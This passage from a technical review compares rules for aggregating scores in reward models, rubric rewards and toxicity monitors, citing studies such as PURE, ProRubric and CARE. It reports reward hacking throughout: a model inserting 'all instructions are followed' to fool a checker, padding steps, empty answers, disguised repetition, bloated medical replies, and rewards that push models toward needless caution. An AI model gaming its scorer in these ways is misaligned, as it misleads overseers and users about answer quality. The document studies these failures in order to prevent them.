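If 1 percent of continuations are toxic, the chance of seeing at least one is 22 percent with 25 samples and 63 percent with 100. Scores from tests with different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable.

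Some current safety tests also take the worst case over repeated attempts, including the jailbreak test in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, mentioned earlier.

### Quotation, reclaimed words and dialect

Toxicity classifiers often react to particular words, so they may wrongly flag a court judgment that quotes a racist threat, or a conversation in which members of a group use a slur for that group among themselves as a friendly term. Averaging would dilute such isolated false alarms in a long text, but with a maximum, a single one can determine the score for the whole text.

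Errors of this kind don't affect all writers equally. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless sentences in one dialect and 0.2 percent in another. If errors are independent, taking the maximum score over 200 sentences wrongly flags 18 percent of texts in the first dialect and 33 percent in the second, which widens the gap from 0.1 to 15 percentage points.

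In practice, errors will cluster in texts that repeat the same expressions. Fewer texts may then be affected, but averaging scores or requiring several high ones will offer less protection against these errors. A classifier that recognises quotation and dialect would help under any aggregation rule. Until such a classifier is reliable, a high maximum score is a better reason to have someone read the passage than to block the text automatically.

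### Measuring the exchange rate

To weigh severity against frequency, researchers would need to measure how many minor errors people consider as bad as one grave error. They could plant errors in long answers that experts have checked. One version of a medical answer would contain a wrong dose, and others would contain 2, 5, 10, 25 or 50 minor errors. Several clinicians would rate each error beforehand, and the study would use only errors whose severity they agreed on.

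Clinicians and ordinary readers would then choose which of two versions they would rather someone relied on. They would see a list of the errors with corrections, because otherwise the study would partly measure whether people notice errors. With 400 independent choices for each kind of pair, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The exchange rate is the number of minor errors at which people choose each version equally often.

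A weighted sum would describe people's judgments well if they consider one wrong dose as bad as 20 wrong dates, and two wrong doses as bad as 40. If most people still prefer a text with 50 minor errors to one with a single wrong dose, a worst-case rule would fit better for grave errors, with an average to compare texts that have no grave errors.

Repeating the choices with texts of 50 and 500 claims would show whether to divide by length. If raters find a wrong dose just as bad in the longer text, dividing by length is a mistake for grave errors, even if it is reasonable for minor ones. A toxicity version could compare one threat with many mild insults. It should include quotations and reclaimed words, and its raters should include people who use the dialects in question.

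Choices between texts show what people find acceptable, which may differ from what causes harm. For medical answers, the clinicians should also estimate how much harm each version is likely to cause patients. If readers treat one wrong dose as equivalent to 20 wrong dates, but the clinicians' estimates put the number in the thousands, a safety monitor should use the clinicians' number.

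## What happens when a model is trained against the rule?

Best-of-N selection applies the rule to answers that already exist. In *reinforcement learning*, a scorer rates a model's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely, so the outputs shift towards whatever the rule rewards. If the scorer overrates answers containing a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one answer in 1,000, it can affect fewer than 1 percent of best-of-8 choices. During training, rewarding those answers can make the phrase more common, so a rare scoring error can become frequent.

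*AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that a model trained to satisfy checklists began to insert claims such as "all instructions are followed" into its answers, which misled the language model that checked the items. The researchers stopped this by adding to every checklist an item that fails answers containing such claims. People trying to avoid detection can exploit any known rule in a similar way.

### What each rule rewards

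Suppose a solution has three steps with quality scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.40. The model could correct the weak step, delete it, or leave it in and add five easy steps that score 0.95 each.

| Change | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Correct the weak step (to 0.90) | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Delete the weak step | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
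| Add five easy steps | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The sum rewards extra steps far more than it rewards the correction. Under the mean, adding five easy steps raises the score almost as much as the correction does, and adding eleven raises it more. The same weakness lets padding raise factuality scores. The minimum doesn't reward filler, but it rewards deleting the weak step as much as correcting it, and the product rewards deleting it more than correcting it.

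Worst-case rules also encourage caution. Suppose a medical answer can either give an exact dose or tell the reader to ask a pharmacist. The scorer gives the dose 0.95 if it is right and 0.10 if it is wrong, and always gives the referral 0.80. Every other sentence scores 0.90. If the model gets the dose right 85 percent of the time, that sentence has an expected score of 0.82, so training on the mean rewards giving the dose. The other sentences cap the minimum at 0.90, so the expected minimum is 0.78 with the dose and 0.80 with the referral, and training on the minimum rewards the referral.

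The value of this caution depends on the task, but rewarding deletion is usually a defect. A developer can counter it by checking the final answer or by using criteria taken from the question, because a missing item then counts as a failure.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a step is the expected sum of its own reward and all later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

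Here γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main reason why models learn to exploit process reward models (PRMs). Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If step w has the lowest score, then

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

Steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it. Later steps get zero because they no longer affect the minimum.

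To avoid rewriting the training software, PURE transforms each reward and then adds the results as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The total is the score under the softmax-weighted rule, which gives the most weight to low scores. The worst step, w, has exp(d/T) times the weight of a step that scores d higher. This ratio grows without limit as the temperature T falls to zero, so in the limit the worst step keeps its full reward and every other reward becomes zero. The rewards from any step onward then add up to the minimum score if that step is w or earlier, and to zero if it is later.

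The table applies this to a wrong solution from the paper, with γ = 1. Steps 1 to 3 plan the solution, and steps 4 to 9 carry it out. The last four columns show the value of each step before the training method subtracts a baseline.

| Step | PRM score | Sum | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
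| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |

Training with the sum makes the planning steps more likely and the rest less likely, so the model can learn to plan without ever solving the problem. Training with the minimum makes every step up to the worst one less likely, including correct planning. Ordinary training on final answers also penalises correct planning, because it lowers the probability of everything in a wrong solution.

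### What PURE achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems, with T = 0.1. One version used only PRM scores, another used only final-answer checks, and a third used PRM scores for all the problems plus answer checks for 10 percent of them. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across five maths tests.

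| Model | Before training | PRM only | Answer checks only | PRM and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

On one of these tests, the versions with a PRM matched the accuracy of answer checks alone in about 30 percent as many training steps. When the researchers used the sum instead of the minimum, training collapsed at step 25, even with the 10 percent of answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30 percent, lower than before training.

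The 53.3 percent result depends heavily on AMC23, a contest with 40 problems, where the combined version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.5 percent and the other two versions scored 60. On the other four tests, the combined version averaged 46.0 percent, and the other versions averaged 45.4 and 45.3. For the other two models, the combined version still led by more than two points on those four tests. Adding answer checks therefore plausibly helps, but probably by less than the best result suggests.

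These experiments give good evidence against summing PRM scores, but they don't compare the minimum with a plain mean. The closest test is the one that varied T, since the transformed total approaches the mean as T grows. Average accuracy was 42.8 percent at both T = 0.01 and T = 1, and 45.6 percent at T = 0.1. But the scores reported for T = 0.1 all match those of the PRM-only version in the main results, even though this test was supposed to include answer checks. One set is probably a copying error, so the apparent advantage of T = 0.1 is unreliable.

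### Failures that the minimum did not prevent

Some models learned to write the whole solution as one step, which they could do by leaving out the blank lines where the software splits it. Cheng and colleagues traced this behaviour to their first baseline, which penalised answers with more steps, and corrected the problem by computing the baseline per token.

A more persistent failure was to write almost nothing. In every run that relied only on the PRM, the model eventually produced empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this began at step 270. The researchers attribute the failure to the PRM, which processes text from left to right and so can't detect that nothing will follow a harmless opening. Taking the minimum score doesn't correct this error, because an answer with no wrong steps has no low score to select. Adding the answer checks helped because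 an empty answer never contains the right result.

Answer checks can also fail. In a run with doubled PRM rewards, long and repetitive solutions began to pass the check, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving zero reward to solutions that a repetition detector flagged did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

### Training the scorer through the rule

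*The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses aggregation to train the PRM itself. Its method, *learnable credit assignment*, needs only labels for whether the final answer is right. For each step t, the PRM estimates the probability pₜ that the solution contains an error by that step. A rule combines these estimates, and training compares the result with the label.

When the researchers trained the PRM with the maximum, it soon scored almost every early step near zero, even in wrong solutions, and gave high scores only at the end. At the last step, the PRM has the whole solution as input, so one accurate score there is enough to get the maximum right. The training loss then does not reward locating the error earlier.

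The researchers therefore used the softmax-weighted rule, or *softmax-weighted-sum pooling*. A lower temperature T gives more weight to high error probabilities. Suppose a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 6. One PRM gives an error probability of 1 only at step 10, while another correctly gives 1 from step 6 onwards. Both give 0 at all other steps. Under the maximum rule, both verdicts are 1, so neither PRM has any loss. Under the softmax-weighted rule with T = 1, the first PRM's verdict is 0.23 and its loss is 1.46, while the second's verdict is 0.73 and its loss is 0.31. Training therefore favours the second PRM, which locates the error.

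A PRM that gave all ten steps a score of 1 would do even better on this solution. But it would do worse on correct solutions that start similarly, and the consistency theorem requires enough of these. The theorem assumes that, for some fixed M, no set of error-free openings is more than M times as common in wrong solutions as in right ones. If T is small enough and solutions have a maximum length, the true step labels then uniquely minimise the expected loss, except on openings with zero probability. A small T matters because it reduces the loss for correct labels, which reduces the incentive to mark correct steps as errors. In the example, the loss for correct labels falls from 0.31 to less than 0.0001 at T = 0.1.

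The theorem describes the best possible PRM but doesn't guarantee that training on limited data will find it. It also assumes that an answer is wrong exactly when the reasoning contains an error, which excludes correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. The researchers stop training from adjusting the weights directly, because an early guess about which step is wrong would otherwise tend to reinforce itself. This raised the average F1 score for locating the first error from 62.5 to 64.3 percent in one test.

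In the main experiments, the method produced the highest average F1 among PRMs trained on final answers. It scored 37.6 percent with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 40.2 percent with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 30.9 and 38.1 percent for the next best methods. Answer labels were still a poor substitute for human step labels, since a Qwen PRM trained on those reached 56.5 percent on the same tests. The researchers chose T = 1 using one of the four test sets, which may slightly inflate the averages.

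In best-of-N selection on 500 maths problems, the method averaged 55.2 percent accuracy across three generators and three candidate counts. The next best process reward model averaged 54.2 percent, and majority voting averaged 50.2 percent. The method was best for every generator with 32 or 64 candidates, but for none with 8. Training used the softmax-weighted rule, but selection used the product of the step scores.

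The pooling comparison used 30,000 human-labeled solutions but kept only whether each one contained an error. Softmax weighting with T = 0.2 located errors better than averaging the scores, averaging the activations or two kinds of learned attention, and it nearly matched a PRM trained on every step label. The best T was 0.03 on a dataset covering many subjects, so developers would have to tune it for each task. The paper leaves the use of the resulting PRM in reinforcement learning for future work, so nobody has yet shown that the PRM resists exploitation.

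### Adding up a checklist

Many questions have no final answer that software can check. Developers can instead give a language model a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for a good answer, and set the reward to the weighted sum of the criteria that the answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such a sum. According to its instructions for writing rubrics, an answer that omits an essential item is invalid, but under the weighted sum it loses only that item's points.

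*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of training a model on such a sum. Before training, the researchers edited medical answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. After training, the model wrote four times as much. It answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

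The researchers then kept the same medical criteria and combined them differently. In one version, a group of criteria earned its points only if the answer met all of them. Another gave the whole checklist a single score. Their own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, whose answers were judged by a different language model from the one that gave the training rewards. Coverage measures how well answers meet detailed rubrics, and appropriateness uses physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

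| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

This is the closest to a controlled test of aggregation under training, and it shows that the weighted sum caused part of the damage. It is weaker evidence for strictness, because a single overall score and a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group (36.3) both did as well as ProRubric. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

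Every version also remained far less appropriate than the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so extra material still raises the score, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. The damage depends on the task, since training on a weighted sum made creative and other writing more appropriate.

### Do vetoes help?

A veto keeps the average for ordinary criteria but cancels the reward after a critical failure. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use

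reward = (share of criteria met) × (1 if the answer breaks no veto rule, otherwise 0)

Veto rules are added during training when a language model finds that an answer has exploited the checklist. For example, one prompt asked for a sports broadcast script, but the checklist required only "a script", and the model being trained wrote Python code. The new rule required a broadcast script.

To test the veto, Li and colleagues also trained a model on scores that averaged the same kind of added rules with the other criteria. The veto did better on all eight reported measures, though some gains were small. It raised scores from 80.8 to 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, and from 3.4 to 5.3 on the harder Arena-Hard. A mistaken veto can do more damage than a mistaken criterion in an average, so the rules must be accurate. People agreed with 99.1 percent of the language model's decisions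 about exploitation when it could compare the answer with a good reference answer, but with only 67.1 percent when it could not.

*H²R* (2026) found a larger benefit in maths, where a wrong final answer triggered the veto. A right answer earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning, and a wrong one earned nothing. Accuracy was 45.7 percent with this rule, 41.3 percent with a softer version and 39.1 percent when wrong answers could earn full credit for reasoning. The share of wrong answers with high reasoning scores was 0, 18.7 and 34.2 percent, respectively. These results strongly support a veto when software can reliably check for the failure.

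Other papers combine averages with vetoes but don't clearly show what the veto adds. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cancels the reward if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Average accuracy on 15 image tests was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with final-answer rewards, but the paper also changed how individual criteria are scored. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) cancels credit for listed mistakes such as likely hallucinations. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for the safety of AI agents, limits the penalty to the part of the rubric that contains the broken rule.

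### When strict rewards give no signal

Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt and learn from differences in their rewards. If every answer fails an all-or-nothing test, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight attempts per prompt, a model that passes 5 percent of the time will fail every attempt on 66 percent of prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore recommends waiting until a model sometimes succeeds before restricting rewards for intermediate steps to successful attempts.

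The same problem returns when a model becomes good at a task, because all its answers pass. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of prompts or answers without a learning signal rose from about 40 to 69 percent during training with right-or-wrong rewards. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found that models learned better with partial credit from a rubric than with right-or-wrong rewards.

*AdvancedIF* found the opposite for a model that already met every instruction about half the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1 percent, compared with 53.6 percent when the reward was the share of criteria met. The test was also scored all-or-nothing, which favoured the strict reward, but partial credit still did clearly better on one of the three categories. It might make sense to start with partial credit and add strict conditions as the pass rate rises, although none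 of these experiments tested that schedule directly.

### Testing which rule holds up best

To test which aggregation rule works best when a model is trained against it, researchers would train copies of one model with the same prompts and the same fixed scorer, changing only the rule. They would compare the sum, the mean, the minimum, the top-k mean, a softmax-weighted rule and a mean with a veto. The tasks should include maths problems with known answers and medical questions with long answers that doctors can grade.

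Researchers would need to test each rule with and without a completeness check. Otherwise, the minimum might fail only because it permits empty answers. They should compare models that have changed by similar amounts from the original, because rewards of different sizes can make models change at different speeds. At regular intervals, people who don't know which rule a model was trained on would grade its answers. Researchers would also record length, refusals and irrelevant material.

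The most robust rule would be the one whose score and human grades rise together for longest. If final grades vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, each rule would need about six runs for a three-point difference between two rules to be twice its standard error.

If the minimum beats the mean only when a completeness check is added, its main weakness is that it doesn't penalize omissions. If a mean with a veto does equally well, only critical failures need strict treatment. If every rule fails after a similar amount of training, the scorer is probably the main problem, and the researchers should repeat the test with a scorer trained for each rule and updated on the model's new answers.
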